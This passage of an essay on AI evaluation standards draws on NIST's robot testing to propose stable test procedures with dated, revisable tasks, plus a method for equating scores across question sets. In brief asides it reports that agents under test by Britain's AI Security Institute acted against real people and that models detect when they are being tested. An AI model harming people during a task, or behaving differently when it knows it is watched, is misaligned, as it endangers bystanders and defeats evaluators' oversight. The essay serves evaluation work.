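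The usual reply is that a standard can set the procedure and let the questions change. NIST's robot tests already worked this way. Testers can replace the terrain, targets and tasks with more realistic ones while keeping the apparatus and procedure. For example, a robot might look for a simulated pipe bomb instead of reading an eye chart. NIST also accepts that its data on robots are "short-lived", which is one reason it prefers many quick tests to a few long ones.

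When robots began to do some of the work themselves, NIST kept the same tests but also recorded how much of the time the operator was interacting with the robot. AI evaluators could similarly record how often a person has to help an agent.

NIST's January draft guidance on AI benchmarks supports the reply, at least for tests that software can score, because its advice does not become obsolete when developers change their models. The comment period ended in March, and the international guide that builds on the draft came out in July. Six months is very fast compared with ASTM's usual pace, but NIST did not need a ballot to approve the draft.

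The evidence from agents is less encouraging. NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative is meant to produce standards for systems that act through software tools. By late March, NIST had received about 400 responses to its questions about agent security and held a workshop on classifying agents' use of tools, but it had not yet published its security guidelines for agents.

A classification could last longer than a list of products, because descriptions such as "can spend money" and "can delete files" will still be useful when today's agents are gone. The test procedure is harder to keep stable. Britain's AI Security Institute had to change its rules on internet access after its agents acted against real people. Evaluators also keep having to make tests more realistic because models detect them, a problem robot testers never had.

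A consensus standard for agents might therefore cover only the parts of testing that change slowly, such as recording the configuration, repeating trials, keeping transcripts and reporting abstentions. The institute itself would revise the tasks and the test environment and date each version.

New tasks make scores harder to compare across years. A 40-degree staircase is as steep now as it was in 2011, but 70% on next year's questions may mean something different from 70% on this year's. The institute could run several older models on both sets. If they average 70% on the old questions and 62% on the new ones, the new set is about eight points harder for those models, and evaluators can adjust later scores accordingly. The adjustment becomes less reliable as new models start to fail on different questions than the older models did.

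The arrangement would also give the institute a lot of power, because its choice of tasks can affect which company scores best, and developers would have voted only on the procedure. As NIST did with rescue teams, the institute could ask the agencies and companies that use agents to rank their needs each time it replaces the tasks.
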